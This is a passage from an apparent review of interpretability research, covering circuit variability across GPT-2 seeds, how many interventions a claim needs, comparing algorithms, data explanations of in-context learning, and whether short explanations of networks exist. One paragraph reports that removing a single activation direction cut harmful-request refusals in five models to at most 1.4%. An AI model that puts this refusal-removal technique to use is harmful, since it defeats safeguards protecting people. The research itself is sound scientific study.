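*Contravariance Theory* (Yamins and Nayebi, 2026) gives a mathematical version of the principle for layered networks. It measures a task's difficulty by the number of units in a layer whose nonlinear effect the task requires. It proves that if a linear formula can translate between two networks at one layer and also at the next, each unit the task requires has a matching unit in the other network, apart from a change of scale. For example, if a task requires 60 of the 100 units in a layer, at least 60% of the units must match.

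The proof for rectifiers uses the kink in a unit's response where the unit switches on. A linear formula can't create or remove a kink, so the kinks in the two networks have to correspond.

Yamins and Nayebi also prove that if two networks match at the last layer, they generally match at the earlier layers too. The proof assumes that the networks have no redundant units, and it allows for rare exceptions that training might conceivably favour. It is still unknown whether real networks and brains meet these conditions. Ordinary networks often contain backup components, so many of them may not meet the first condition.

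### Different circuits with the same accuracy

He and colleagues measured how much circuits vary between networks with nearly the same accuracy. Each of the 30 recurrent networks described earlier has six hidden units and needed two to four of them to carry the answer. With so few units, the researchers could test every possible group. The number needed could also change during training while accuracy stayed at 100%.

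They then studied six versions of GPT-2 small, a language model with 144 attention heads. One was OpenAI's original. The other five were trained with a different recipe and differed from each other only in their random seeds. The task was again to name the recipient in a sentence. In each swap, they replaced a group of heads' outputs at the last word with those from another prompt. The swap succeeded if the model then gave the other prompt's answer. The table shows how often swaps succeeded for the best pair and the best three among 14 candidate heads.

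| Model | Best pair | Best three | Heads needed for 90% | Heads needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's original | 46.6% | 90.5% | 3 | 4 |
| Seed 21 | 96.3% | 99.7% | 2 | 2 |
| Seed 49 | 90.7% | 99.2% | 2 | 3 |
| Seed 81 | 97.5% | 99.9% | 2 | 2 |
| Seed 343 | 90.5% | 99.0% | 2 | 3 |
| Seed 777 | 95.6% | 99.7% | 2 | 2 |

At the 90% threshold, all five seed models need two heads, but at 95% two of the models need three. The size of a circuit therefore depends partly on the threshold researchers choose. The models also seem to share an arrangement, because in all five the best pair has one head in layer 8 and the other in layer 9 or 10.

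In each of these five models, only one of the 10,296 possible pairs of heads passed the 90% threshold. This is a much clearer result than the thousands of explanations that Méloux and colleagues found. But He and colleagues asked only where the answer is, which is a narrower question than what algorithm produces it.

### How many interventions a claim needs

He and colleagues also worked out how much evidence it takes to establish a claim such as "at most two heads are enough". A researcher who tests a limited number of prompts could be wrong by chance. Let α be the highest acceptable probability of asserting a false claim. Let *D*\* be the average amount of information that one intervention gives for distinguishing the real network from the most similar one in which the claim is false, using the best choice of interventions. A method that is certain to confirm the claim eventually then needs,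 on average, at least this many interventions:

log(1/α) / *D*\*

If α = 0.05, the natural logarithm log(1/α) is log 20, or about 3. With the same α and *D*\* = 0.01, the minimum is about 3/0.01, or 300 interventions.

A value of about 0.01 arises when the claim requires a success rate above 90% and the true rate is 94%:

*D*\* = 0.94 log(0.94/0.90) + 0.06 log(0.06/0.10) ≈ 0.0102

This gives a minimum of 293 interventions. In one recurrent network with this gap, He and colleagues' method took about 1,280, partly because it had to find a successful group among 42 candidates. Halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of interventions needed. With a gap of two percentage points instead of four, the minimum rose to 1,260 and the actual number to 5,810.

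The same effect explains why the GPT-2 models needed such different numbers of interventions to confirm that two heads are enough. Seed 81, whose best pair succeeds 97.5% of the time, needed about 390, while seed 343, whose best pair succeeds 90.5% of the time, needed about 73,000. No number of interventions is enough if *D*\* is zero, as it is when researchers can see only the outputs of two networks that behave identically.

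Researchers usually test a fixed batch of prompts and report the result. When a claim was false by half a percentage point, this practice still confirmed it 38% of the time with 100 prompts and 16% of the time with 2,000.

He and colleagues next tried their method on seven language models with 0.4 to 7.6 billion parameters. The tasks were naming the recipient, recalling a country's capital and answering multiple-choice questions. They recorded each claim, and the number of interventions they expected it to require, before running the test. They confirmed 220 of 223 claims, using between 32 and about 45,000 interventions for each. For 89% of the confirmed claims, the number of interventions was within the predicted range.

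Models with similar accuracy again had different circuits. In the Qwen2.5 family, recalling capitals needed exactly two heads in the 1.5-billion-parameter model and exactly three in the 0.5- and 3-billion-parameter models. Establishing an exact number also required showing that no smaller group was enough, and ruling out every pair of heads took between 100,000 and 300,000 interventions per model.

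The same approach was used to study refusals. In five models that refused 65% to 91% of harmful requests, removing one direction from the activations reduced the refusal rate to at most 1.4%. Between 120 and 200 interventions were enough to confirm that a model has a direction whose removal prevents refusals on more than 90% of harmful requests.

Claims such as "some group of three heads is enough" are useful partly because they don't require a unique explanation. This one remains true if another group would also work. But it doesn't specify what the heads compute, so it could be true of two models that use different algorithms.

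### Comparing algorithms without writing them down

Normally, researchers have to describe the algorithms in two networks before they can compare them, as they did with the Clock and Pizza accounts of modular addition. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose a way to skip this step. Their idea is that two algorithms are equivalent if every network that carries out one also carries out the other. They estimate this as follows:

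1. Find the circuit for the task in each network.
2. Make variants of each network by changing components outside its circuit. These changes should leave the algorithm intact.
3. Check whether the first network's activations are closer to those of its own variant or to those of the second network. Closeness means how well a linear formula translates between the two.
4. Do the same starting from the second network, and repeat with many variants.

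A network's own variant should be closer only about half the time if the networks share an algorithm, and nearly always if they don't. The method turns how often this happens into a score from 0 to 1, called congruity. The score is 1 if a network's own variant is closer in 100 of 200 comparisons, 0.2 if it is closer in 180, and 0 if it is closer in all 200.

Sun and Toneva tested the score on networks that check whether a list contains each of the numbers from 1 to 10 exactly once. They designed six solutions, four based on sorting and two on counting, and made 100 networks for each. Pairs of networks with the same solution had high scores. The average score was 0.43 among the sorting solutions and 0.01 between sorting and counting solutions, so the score also reflects how closely related two algorithms are. This makes it harder to choose a cutoff for calling two algorithms the same.

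They also compared language models on the task of naming the recipient. Earlier researchers had found that GPT-2 models use one circuit for this and Pythia models of various sizes use another. Scores averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. If such results hold up, researchers could explain a small model and apply the explanation to a larger one. For this task, the results suggest that Pythia-160M could stand in for Pythia-2.8B, which is more than 15 times as large.

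The method still depends on finding a circuit first. If a network has many valid circuits, as in the experiments by Méloux and colleagues, choosing a different circuit would produce different variants and possibly a different score. Sun and Toneva also measure closeness with linear formulas, so they could miss a shared algorithm if no linear formula can translate between the ways the two networks store its variables.

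## Explaining the solution by its data, its training or a simpler model

Two networks trained with the same code on the same data can still have different circuits. One response is to explain a network by its training procedure and data. Another is to replace the network with a simpler model that behaves nearly the same way. Neither approach requires dividing the network into parts, but both leave things out.

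### The training code

In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) point out that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects. Researchers understand those lines and can teach them to students. But the trained network has millions of weights, and Lillicrap and Kording know of nobody who can explain how it tells a cat from a dog, except by pointing to the weights.

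Lillicrap and Kording argue that we should expect this because some tasks can't be compressed. There are 255,168 possible games of tic-tac-toe, but a player who follows three rules is unbeatable. In Go, any small set of rules leaves out a lot that would improve play. Recognising objects is also hard to compress, because the world is full of facts that don't follow from general principles. For example, balloons are made of rubber or foil, and children and clowns often hold them. A network has to store such facts in its weights. Lillicrap and Kording cite evidence that networks trained on ImageNet can't readily be compressed below about 100,000 adjustable numbers, and people can't read the compressed versions either.

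They therefore suggest dividing an explanation into principles and data. The principles are the network's design, its loss and its learning rule, which fit into a few equations. Nobody can take in all the data, but we can understand how the principles turn data into a working network. This understanding is also more useful for building new systems, since someone with only the weights has a network for only one task.

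Lillicrap and Kording accept that researchers may one day find a compact way to describe trained networks. They say a useful description would let programmers write a good network for image recognition or Go directly, without training. GPT-6 Astra's hand-written Breakout network is an example of this for a much simpler task.

The main problem with explaining a network by its training code is that the same code can produce different solutions. Networks with the same ResNet-50 design relied on texture or on shape depending on their training images, and GPT-2 models that differed only in their random seeds had different circuits. An auditor can't tell from the training code whether a particular network has a hidden fault.

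The code, data and seed together determine the network, at least if the hardware adds no variation. But they are another complete description that doesn't explain the network, because we usually have to run the training to find out what it produces. Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, argue that researchers often can't predict even the general character of the result. In one study they discuss, a network learned its task with one method of drawing the starting weights but failed with another that differed in a single parameter. In a second study, changing one training image too slightly for people to see reversed a network's predictions on 16 of 30 test images.

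Stein and Raidl conclude that some of this opacity may be impossible to remove. But a process that is unpredictable in detail can still follow simple laws at a coarser scale, and they suggest looking for that scale.

### Properties of the data

Researchers can test whether a property of the data causes a behaviour by changing that property, keeping everything else the same and training again. Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022), in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, did this for in-context learning, a model's ability to learn from examples in its prompt without changing its weights. Large language models had developed this ability although nobody had designed their training to produce it.

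Chan and colleagues suspected that the cause was partly the statistics of language. Words are bursty, meaning that a rare name may appear many times in one article and not at all in most others. To test this, they trained small transformers on images of handwritten characters. Each training sequence showed eight characters, each followed by its label, and then a ninth for the network to label. A character's label stayed the same throughout training.

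In a bursty sequence, the ninth character also appeared three times among the first eight. The network could therefore copy the label from the sequence or recall it from its weights. Another character also appeared three times, so giving the most common label would not work. In the remaining sequences, the researchers chose the characters at random. They then used two tests to find out which strategy a network had learned:

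- **Learning in context.** The sequence contains two characters that the network has never seen, with the labels 0 and 1 assigned at random. The network can get the answer only from the sequence.
- **Learning in the weights.** The characters are familiar and have their usual labels, but the one in question doesn't appear earlier in the sequence. The network can get the answer only from its weights.

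As the number of bursty sequences in training increased, networks got better at learning in context and worse at learning in their weights. Increasing the number of characters from 100 to 1,600, which made each one rarer, had the same effect. In-context learning needed both burstiness and a large number of rare characters.

Real language models can learn in both ways, possibly because of how word frequencies are distributed. In many languages, a word's frequency is roughly proportional to 1 divided by its rank, a pattern known as Zipf's law. If 12,800 characters follow this law, the ten most common make up about 29% of draws and the rarest appears about once in 128,000. Networks trained on such data memorised the common characters and also learned new ones in context. They lost the ability to learn in context when the distribution was much more uneven, and they failed to memorise characters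 when all were equally common.

The architecture mattered as well as the data. Recurrent networks of the same size, trained on the same kind of sequences, never did better than chance on the in-context test.

Later work has made the data explanation more precise. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, studied induction heads, which help a model continue a repeated sequence. They found that whether these heads form depends strongly on how often pairs of neighbouring tokens recur in the training data and how reliably the first token of a pair predicts the second. When only 30% of the training passages contained a repeated pair, no induction heads formed.

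They also found a formula for when the heads start to form:

*N* ≈ 574,000 × *B*^0.63 × *C*^0.38

*N* is the number of training tokens the model has seen, *B* is the number of passages in each batch, and *C* is the length of a passage in tokens. For batches of 16 passages of 1,024 tokens each, the formula gives about 46 million tokens. Model size, from 50 million to 7 billion parameters, made no significant difference.

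But repetition does not explain everything that researchers call in-context learning. In *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) trained two billion-parameter models on the same text. For one model, they ignored the loss on every token that it could have predicted by copying what followed an earlier matching pair, which removed 31.7% of the tokens from the training signal.

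After 5,000 training steps, the ordinary model repeated random sequences with 93.7% accuracy and the altered model with 13.3%. A control model, for which the researchers had ignored the same number of randomly chosen tokens, scored 93.5%. The altered model therefore copied poorly because of which tokens the researchers had ignored rather than how many.

The altered model could still do tasks in which copying does not give the answer, such as answering "Cairo" for Egypt after seeing Greece paired with Athens and China with Beijing. By the end of training, it averaged 19.5% on 34 such tasks, against 20.6% for the ordinary model. Some of the ordinary model's success came from prompts that happened to include the right answer. With those prompts excluded, the altered model did better, scoring 22.1% against 15.1%. These results come from one seed for each model.

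In Chan and colleagues' test, the right label always appeared in the sequence, so their findings may apply mainly to copying. Their experiments also don't show how burstiness has its effect. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) suggests that burstiness may help by bringing related items closer together, which would have the same effect as a shorter context.

### Deriving the order of learning

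Mathematics can sometimes show why a property of the data has the effect it does. Children generally learn broad distinctions, such as animals and plants, before finer ones, such as birds and fish. Neural networks trained on facts about living things do the same. *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018) derives this order from the structure of the facts and the way the networks learn.

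They simplified the network to two layers of weights with no nonlinear function:

*ŷ* = *W*₂*W*₁*x*

The input *x* identifies an item and the output *ŷ* lists its predicted properties. Such a network can compute only what a single layer could, but it learns differently because the weights in the two layers multiply.

We can see how with four items adapted from their example: a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. All four grow, the animals move and the plants have roots. Each also has a property of its own: the canary flies, the salmon swims, the oak has bark and the rose has petals. Singular value decomposition, a standard technique, splits this table of facts into patterns called modes. One mode captures what all four items share, another separates the animals from the plants, a third separates the canary from the salmon, and a fourth separates the oak from the rose. Each mode has a strength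 *s*, which is greater for modes that explain more of the table.

Saxe and colleagues assumed that the weights start out small and random and that the inputs are uncorrelated. The network then learns each mode separately. If *a*(*t*) is how strongly the network represents a mode at time *t*, then

*a*(*t*) = *s* e^(2*st*/τ) / (e^(2*st*/τ) − 1 + *s*/*a*₀)

where *a*₀ is the starting value and τ sets the unit of time. The value stays small for a while, rises quickly and levels off at *s*. It comes within *a*₀ of *s* after a time of about (τ/*s*) ln(*s*/*a*₀). For a network with only one layer, the time is about τ ln(*s*/*a*₀). The table gives these times in units of τ, with *a*₀ = 0.001.

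| Mode | Strength | Time with two layers | Time with one layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| What all four items share | 2.65 | 3.0 | 7.9 |
| Animals or plants | 1.73 | 4.3 | 7.5 |
| Canary or salmon | 1.00 | 6.9 | 6.9 |

The two-layer network learns the broad distinction between animals and plants well before the fine one between the canary and the salmon. At time 3, it has learned 95% of the broad distinction but only 29% of the fine one. A one-layer network learns both at nearly the same time.

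The difference arises because a mode's strength in the two-layer network is the product of a weight in each layer. The gradient for each weight is proportional to the other weight, so neither can grow quickly while both are small. A mode that is stronger in the data gives both weights larger gradients, so this slow phase ends sooner. Saxe and colleagues showed that when items are related like species on an evolutionary tree, broader distinctions are stronger in the data, so the network learns them earlier.

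The theory also predicts temporary mistakes. In the example, the mode that all items share and the mode for animals each add 0.25 to the prediction that a salmon can fly, because the canary flies. The mode that separates the canary from the salmon subtracts 0.5, but the network learns it last. The prediction therefore rises to about 0.38 before falling to zero. Children make similar mistakes that they can't have learned from experience, such as saying that worms have bones.

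This explains the order of learning but not what any hidden unit does. The equations determine the hidden activations only up to a rotation, so they predict how similar the network's representations of two items will be but not which units represent them. The network is also linear, so it cannot solve tasks such as detecting when exactly one of two inputs is on.

### The case for a general theory

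*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) argues that results like this are the beginnings of a general theory, called learning mechanics. Like much of physics, this theory would predict overall quantities instead of tracking every part. As evidence, the paper points to solvable models, the simpler behaviour of networks as they become infinitely wide, and simple laws that relate performance to a model's size. Some of this work already has practical uses, such as letting engineers choose a learning rate on a narrow network and reuse it on a much wider one, provided they scale the network's other settings correctly.

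One of their examples suggests that training settings can determine whether there is a clear mechanism to find. A network with 200 hidden units, whose output is multiplied by a fixed number, learns to imitate a network with three. If that number is 0.1, the weights of the larger network's hidden units change a lot and cluster around the three directions that the smaller network uses. If it is 30, the loss still falls, but the weights barely move and remain nearly random.

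Simon and colleagues compare mechanistic interpretability to biology and their own approach to physics, and think that each needs the other. They see three things that research on mechanisms lacks:

- **Quantitative laws.** Most of its findings are qualitative and depend on people's judgement.
- **Precise assumptions.** Researchers often assume that features are directions, that circuits occupy particular components, that few features matter for any one input, and that complex computations combine simpler ones. A theory could say when these assumptions hold.
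- **Reasons why mechanisms form.** Researchers have concentrated on describing the mechanisms in trained networks. The work on grokking and induction heads is a partial exception.

Aoyama and colleagues' formula is a modest example of what Simon and colleagues want, since it predicts when a known mechanism, the induction head, will appear. But researchers had to discover induction heads before anyone could look for such a formula. Simon and colleagues accept that their theory would be too low-level to answer questions about meaning by itself. They also say that no general solvable model yet covers networks that, like practical ones, are nonlinear in both their inputs and their weights.

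### Replacing the network with a simpler model

The remaining approach is to replace the network with a simpler model. According to Carvalho and Lampinen, Joshua Peterson and colleagues fitted a flexible network to a large set of people's risky choices, then derived from it a blend of decision theories that predicted those choices about as well as the network did.

With two theories, a blend of this kind has the form

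*P* = *wP*₁ + (1 − *w*)*P*₂

where *P*₁ and *P*₂ are the probabilities that each theory gives for taking a gamble, and *w* depends on the problem. If the theories give 70% and 20%, the blend gives 60% when *w* is 0.8 and 30% when *w* is 0.2. The theories themselves are well understood, so what remains to be explained is how the problem determines *w*. The flexible network helps by showing how predictable the choices are, which tells researchers how much accuracy a simpler model gives up.

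Researchers can also build in simplicity from the start. *Cognitive Model Discovery via Disentangled RNNs* (Miller, Eckstein and colleagues, 2023) fitted recurrent networks to the choices of rats that repeatedly picked the left or right side for a possible reward. The chance of reward on each side drifted over time, so remembering recent results helped the rats choose.

Each network had five internal variables, and a separate small network updated each one. Noise limited the information that a variable could carry from one choice to the next, and training penalized every variable that carried any. A variable therefore stayed in use only if it improved the predictions enough to outweigh the penalty.

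Miller and colleagues first tried this on artificial rats whose method they knew. One kept a running average *Q* of the rewards on each side and updated only the side it had just chosen:

*Q* ← 0.7*Q* + 0.3*r*

Here *r* is 1 after a reward and 0 otherwise. An average of 0.5 rises to 0.65 after a reward and falls to 0.35 without one. The fitted network used only two of its five variables, and these closely followed the two averages. The researchers plotted each variable's next value against its current one and saw that each variable changed only after a choice of its own side.

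The method predicted real rats' choices about as well as the best hand-designed model and an unrestricted network did. On another task, in which rats judged which side had produced more pulses, it found a strategy similar to the best hand-designed model's. The result depends partly on the penalty, because a higher one gives a simpler model that may predict less well. Miller and colleagues treat the variables the method finds as predictions to test against brain recordings.

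Another group gave the network very few hidden units, which makes the whole solution much easier to see. With a single unit, as in the one-bit memory described earlier, a researcher can draw one curve for each possible input and use the curves to predict what the network will do. But having few units doesn't guarantee that each one has a separate meaning. Miller and colleagues encourage separate meanings by giving every variable its own update rule. They recommend comparing the two approaches on the same data.

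Researchers could use the same methods to fit a small network to the choices of a large one. They could then test the result much more directly than they can with a rat, by looking for the small network's variables inside the large network and swapping their values between inputs.

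## Which level of description explains, and when no short explanation exists

Researchers have explained a trained network's behaviour in terms of its weights, its algorithm or its training history. Neuroscientists and philosophers were arguing about the same choice for brains long before deep learning. Some of them also doubt that every network has an explanation short enough for a person to understand.

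### Marr's three levels

The neuroscientist David Marr argued in 1982 that we can describe any information-processing system at three levels. The network that adds two numbers modulo 113 has a fairly good description at each level.

| Level | Question | Answer for the modular addition network |
|---|---|---|
| Computational | What problem does the system solve, and why does its strategy suit the problem? | It adds two numbers modulo 113. Angles suit this because angles and remainders both return to their starting point. |
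| Algorithmic | How does it represent the numbers, and what steps does it follow? | It represents each number by waves at a few frequencies, combines the waves, and picks the answer with the highest total score. |
| Implementation | What carries out the steps? | Four attention heads and 512 neurons, whose weights a computer chip multiplies and adds. |

The levels are partly independent, so a complete description at one level can leave another undetermined. Two networks can solve the same problem with different algorithms, as networks A and B did earlier, and one algorithm can run on different weights or different chips. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that we already know essentially everything about a network's implementation. We usually don't know the algorithm, and they judge an explanation's faithfulness at that level.

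Dividing descriptions into three levels is also a simplification. Geiger and colleagues give the example of gradient descent, which is an algorithm. Adam, a popular version of it, specifies how to update each weight, and a program that runs Adam also has to fix the learning rate. Each description is more detailed than the last, and there is no clear point where the algorithm ends and the implementation begins.

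### A neuroscientist's view of a microprocessor

Neuroscientists hope that enough data about the brain's parts will reveal how it processes information. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) tests this hope on a chip that engineers already understand at every level, the MOS 6502 processor used in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. Another team had photographed the chip through a microscope, mapped its 3,510 transistors and their connections, and built a simulator that computes the voltage on every wire.

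Engineering students learn that such a chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and switches on the parts that carry it out, such as an adder or a register (a small store for one number). Then it fetches the next instruction. The adder is made of logic gates, each built from a few transistors. Jonas and Kording wanted to know whether the standard methods of neuroscience would lead to anything like this description.

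They used the start-up of three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the behaviours to study, and removed transistors one at a time, much as neuroscientists study the effects of brain damage. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect on the games, and removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three. Removing one of the rest stopped some games but not others, which might lead a researcher who knew nothing about processors to conclude that some transistors are specific to Donkey Kong.

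That conclusion would be wrong, because each transistor does a simple job that isn't specific to any game. Suppose a transistor helps the adder carry a 1 into the last place. If Donkey Kong is the only game that needs this carry while starting up, removing the transistor will stop only that game. But any other program that needed the same carry would fail too.

Other methods produced results that looked just as much like neuroscience:

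- Some transistors switched on more or less often depending on the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen. Jonas and Kording display five with strong preferences of this kind, and they know that none of the five is directly related to the pixel's brightness.
- A statistical test of which regions influence which others correctly found that the registers affect the accumulator, where the chip keeps its running result. For Pitfall, it missed the influence in the other direction.
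- A method that reduced the activity of all the transistors to six patterns found ones that matched the chip's clock and its signal for switching between reading and writing memory. Both signals are real, but knowing about them says little about how the chip processes information.

The methods therefore found a lot of structure, some of it real, but did not reveal the cycle of fetching and decoding instructions or the hierarchy of parts that carries it out. Studies of neural networks could fail in the same way, because ablation and the search for what activates a neuron closely resemble these methods.

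### How far the comparison goes

Jonas and Kording warn against generalising too freely from a chip to a brain. Neurons are slower than transistors and have far more inputs, brains do much more in parallel, and evolution does not work like a small team of engineers. But they also argue that many of the differences should make the chip easier to understand. It has only one type of transistor and no randomness, and the simulator allows any experiment.

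The choice of behaviours may have made the methods look worse than they are. Starting a game uses many of the chip's functions, so a failure could come from any of them. Jonas and Kording accept that removing transistors would have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single operation. The modular addition network comes close to doing that, which may be one reason removing its key frequencies was so informative.

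Trained networks are open to any experiment, like the chip, but they often have backups, like brains, so removing a part is less likely to stop the network from working. Researchers can also propose an algorithm and predict what will happen when they swap internal states between inputs, a method Jonas and Kording did not try on the chip. Jonas and Kording say that a hypothesis about the right structure would be fairly easy to test. On this view, the hard part is coming up with the hypothesis, and more data does not necessarily help.

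### Three explanations of one mistake

The main philosophical accounts of explanation are easiest to compare on a single case. In the task described earlier, a network receives two pairs of items and should output "yes" if the items match in both pairs or in neither, and "no" otherwise. Suppose it receives two identical diamonds, then a broad smile and a slightly weaker one. Only the diamonds match, so the correct output is "no", but the network outputs "yes".

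Suppose also that the network represents the two smiles by *x*₃ = 1.0 and *x*₄ = 0.9, and compares them with two hidden units, where *r* is the rectifier:

*r*(*x*₃ − *x*₄ − 0.2) and *r*(*x*₄ − *x*₃ − 0.2)

Mechanists hold that we explain a behaviour by describing the parts that produce it, what each part does and how they work together. They would say that the smiles differ by 0.1, which is less than the 0.2 needed to activate either unit, so both units output zero and the later layers receive the same signal as they would for identical faces. Ayonrinde and Jaburi apply this view to networks and require an explanation to trace an unbroken chain from cause to effect. They exclude correlations, general laws, and explanations by purpose, such as "the heart is for pumping blood". A mechanistic explanation is useful because it leads directly to a repair. In this case, lowering the threshold from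 0.2 to 0.05 would correct the mistake. In a large network, however, the chain might run through thousands of units, and a list of their activations would not help anyone understand the mistake.

Geiger and colleagues explain the mistake through a higher-level algorithm, as long as swap tests tie the algorithm's variables to parts of the network. Their algorithm for this task has one variable for whether the first pair matches and another for whether the second does. Here the second variable is "match" when it should be "differ". If researchers replace the two units' activations with those from two clearly different faces, the network should answer "no". That result would show that the error is in comparing the faces and not in the later steps.

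A network that makes even one mistake does not carry out the algorithm exactly. A modified algorithm that counts very similar smiles as a match would fit the network better, and under that algorithm the network's answer would be correct. Geiger and colleagues suggest reasons why the original might still be the better explanation. A simpler algorithm may predict more in general. And if the system around the network treats the answer as an error and tends to correct it, the original algorithm describes what the network is moving towards. Here, though, the modified algorithm seems more useful for prediction, since it also predicts mistakes on other pairs of similar smiles.

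According to Cao and Yamins, the constraints that shaped a system can also explain why it has the form it does. Perhaps all the training images showed either clear smiles or clear frowns, and two images of the same expression often differed slightly. Ignoring small differences would then have improved the network's score. Researchers could test this by adding pairs of slightly different smiles, labelled as different, to the training data and retraining the network.

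Cao and Yamins give the example of V1, the first area of the cortex to process what we see. Many of its neurons respond to edges at particular angles, and a short formula describes their responses quite well. The formula multiplies a wave by a bell-shaped curve, so we can see from it how adding or removing an angle would affect edge detection. It does not explain why the brain has such neurons. Bruno Olshausen and David Field showed that similar patterns arise in a network trained to transmit images accurately with as little activity as possible. Deep networks trained to recognise objects predict V1's responses even better, even though they were not fitted to brain recordings. Nobody has a short formula for the weights of these networks.

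An explanation of this kind is only as strong as the constraints it relies on. The task explains a feature if nearly every network that does the task must have it, but if very different networks would do equally well, the outcome is largely an accident of the network's history. The contravariance principle, described earlier, is a claim about which of these cases is more common for hard tasks. The training data might explain why the network ignores small differences, but probably not why its threshold is 0.2 rather than 0.15.

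The detail we need in an explanation depends on our purpose. To repair the number-comparing network, we need to know the threshold; to predict its answers, the algorithm; and to choose data for the next network, the constraints. This might suggest that the right explanation is whichever one suits our purpose. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that the best explanation depends on what people want to do with it and on the concepts they already have. They cite Dmitry Vaintrob's maxim that we can only interpret a network at some chosen scale of precision.

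A purpose determines which question to ask and how much detail the answer needs, but not whether the answer is true. If the threshold were 0.05, the mechanistic explanation above would be false for everyone. The three accounts mostly answer different questions about the same mistake, so they conflict much less than they seem to.

### Fitting the data without a rule

All three accounts assume that a reasonably compact explanation exists. Hasson, Nastase and Goldstein (2020) argue in *Direct-fit to nature* that there often isn't one. In their view, brains and artificial networks both adjust a huge number of connections until they fit a huge number of examples. They then handle new cases by interpolating, or estimating an answer from similar cases they have already seen, which doesn't require a simple rule.

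They illustrate this with a network that has three hidden layers of 300 neurons and about 180,600 adjustable weights. They trained it on 10,000 points from a sine wave, with *x* between −5 and 5. On new points in that range, it was as accurate as the formula for the wave. It failed outside the range, where the formula still works. They then trained the same kind of network on a wiggly, randomly generated curve, with *x* between −15 and 15. It also predicted new points well, even though this curve has no simple formula.

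Hasson and colleagues conclude that we should be careful about saying a network has learned a rule. We can find something like a sine function in the first network, but only because the researchers put one into the data. They compare training with evolution, which also produces complicated solutions without any insight into the problem. Biologists do not expect a short formula for a giraffe, but they have a simple theory of how giraffes came about. The equivalent for networks is a description of the design, the learning rule, the goal of training and the structure of the data. Lillicrap and Kording take a similar position.

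The approach does lead to useful predictions. Hasson and colleagues describe FaceNet, a face recognition network trained on 200 million images of 8 million people, which also works well on people who weren't in the training images. They predict, without needing to look inside the network, that it would be poor at recognising East Asian faces if it were trained only on Western ones.

However, showing that a rule comes from the data doesn't settle whether the network uses it. The modular addition network also got its rule from the structure of its data. But removing the waves destroyed its performance, and keeping only the waves preserved it, so the rule describes what this network does and not just its data. Hasson and colleagues also limit their claim. They think human thought at its best does find general rules and apply them to quite new situations, and they leave open how this ability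 could develop from direct fitting.

Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, takes a position in between. A network with rectifiers divides its inputs into regions and computes a simple linear function within each one. Freeborn argues that such a patchwork can still capture real patterns, meaning patterns that can be described more briefly than by listing the data and that allow predictions better than chance. But the network's knowledge usually consists of many fragments, each reliable in its own area, instead of a few principles that apply everywhere. The heuristics that language models appear to use for arithmetic would fit this description. If Freeborn is right, an accurate explanation of many networks will be a long list of local rules.

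### Solutions that cannot be compressed

A solution may have no short explanation because the data it reproduces is incompressible, meaning that no computer program much shorter than the data can produce it. Suppose we label each of 1,000 photographs by tossing a coin, then train a network to memorise the labels. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible lists of labels but fewer than 2⁹⁹¹ programs at least ten bits shorter than the list, so fewer than one list in 500 can be produced by a program that short. For nearly all such networks, the best explanation of how it chooses a label is therefore the list itself.

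By contrast, a network might report whether the number of ones in a sequence is odd or even. There are also 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences of 1,000 binary digits, but one sentence is enough to work out the right answer for any of them. Both networks might have the same number of weights, so a large file of weights doesn't show that the solution is complicated.

Networks that do well on new examples can't be pure lists, because a list of coin tosses doesn't help predict the next toss. In a well-known experiment by Zhang and colleagues, discussed by Hasson and colleagues, the same type of network learned both correct and randomly shuffled labels for a set of images almost perfectly, but it could label new images only after training on the correct ones. Ayonrinde and Jaburi take a network's success on new data as a sign that it contains structure, which makes a shorter description possible.

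Even a greatly compressed description can be far too long to read. For image recognition, Lillicrap and Kording cite an estimate of about 100,000 numbers. Cao and Yamins see no good reason to expect a short formula for the product of a long optimisation process, whether a network or a brain. Compression alone is also not enough, since, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi note, zipping a file makes it smaller but doesn't usually help anyone understand it.

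A network may also rely on what Ayonrinde and Jaburi call alien concepts, which matter to its behaviour but which nobody could translate into terms people understand. They call the opposite view explanatory optimism. Its strong form holds that people could understand everything important about how a network behaves, given enough time, good explanations and suitable tools. Its weak form holds that they could understand most of what matters. Ayonrinde and Jaburi don't argue that either form is true, but they think research on mechanisms depends on at least the weak one.

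When we fail to find a short explanation, we can rarely be sure that none exists, because no general procedure can determine the length of the shortest description. For example, readers kept finding more structure in the 432-weight network in *AlgZoo* after its creators had got stuck, though it still has no full explanation.

### Why searching for the smallest circuit is hard

Even when a compact explanation exists, it may take too long to find. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, so there are 2¹⁴⁴, or about 2 × 10⁴³, possible groups of heads. Testing them all at a billion per second would take about 7 × 10²⁶ years, and testing every group of neurons would take far longer.

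Clever methods can sometimes avoid checking every possibility, but Federico Adolfi, Martina Vilas and Todd Wareham proved in 2024 that many versions of circuit search are intractable even for simple layered networks. Under standard assumptions, no method can solve every case of these problems in a reasonable time as the networks grow. Many versions remain intractable even if an approximate answer is enough. These results concern the worst case, so a search could still be fast in a particular trained network, whose structure may make the problem easier.

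Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham also proved that some more modest searches are feasible. One simple method goes through the components once and permanently removes each one the behaviour can do without. For 144 heads this takes only 144 tests. But suppose head 1 can produce the behaviour alone, and heads 2, 3 and 4 can produce it together. The method removes head 1 because the behaviour survives without it. It then can't remove any of the other three, so it ends with a circuit three times as large as necessary.

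Every part of a circuit found in this way is needed once the rest of the network is removed, but the circuit may not be the smallest or the only one.

### Full explanations or useful parts

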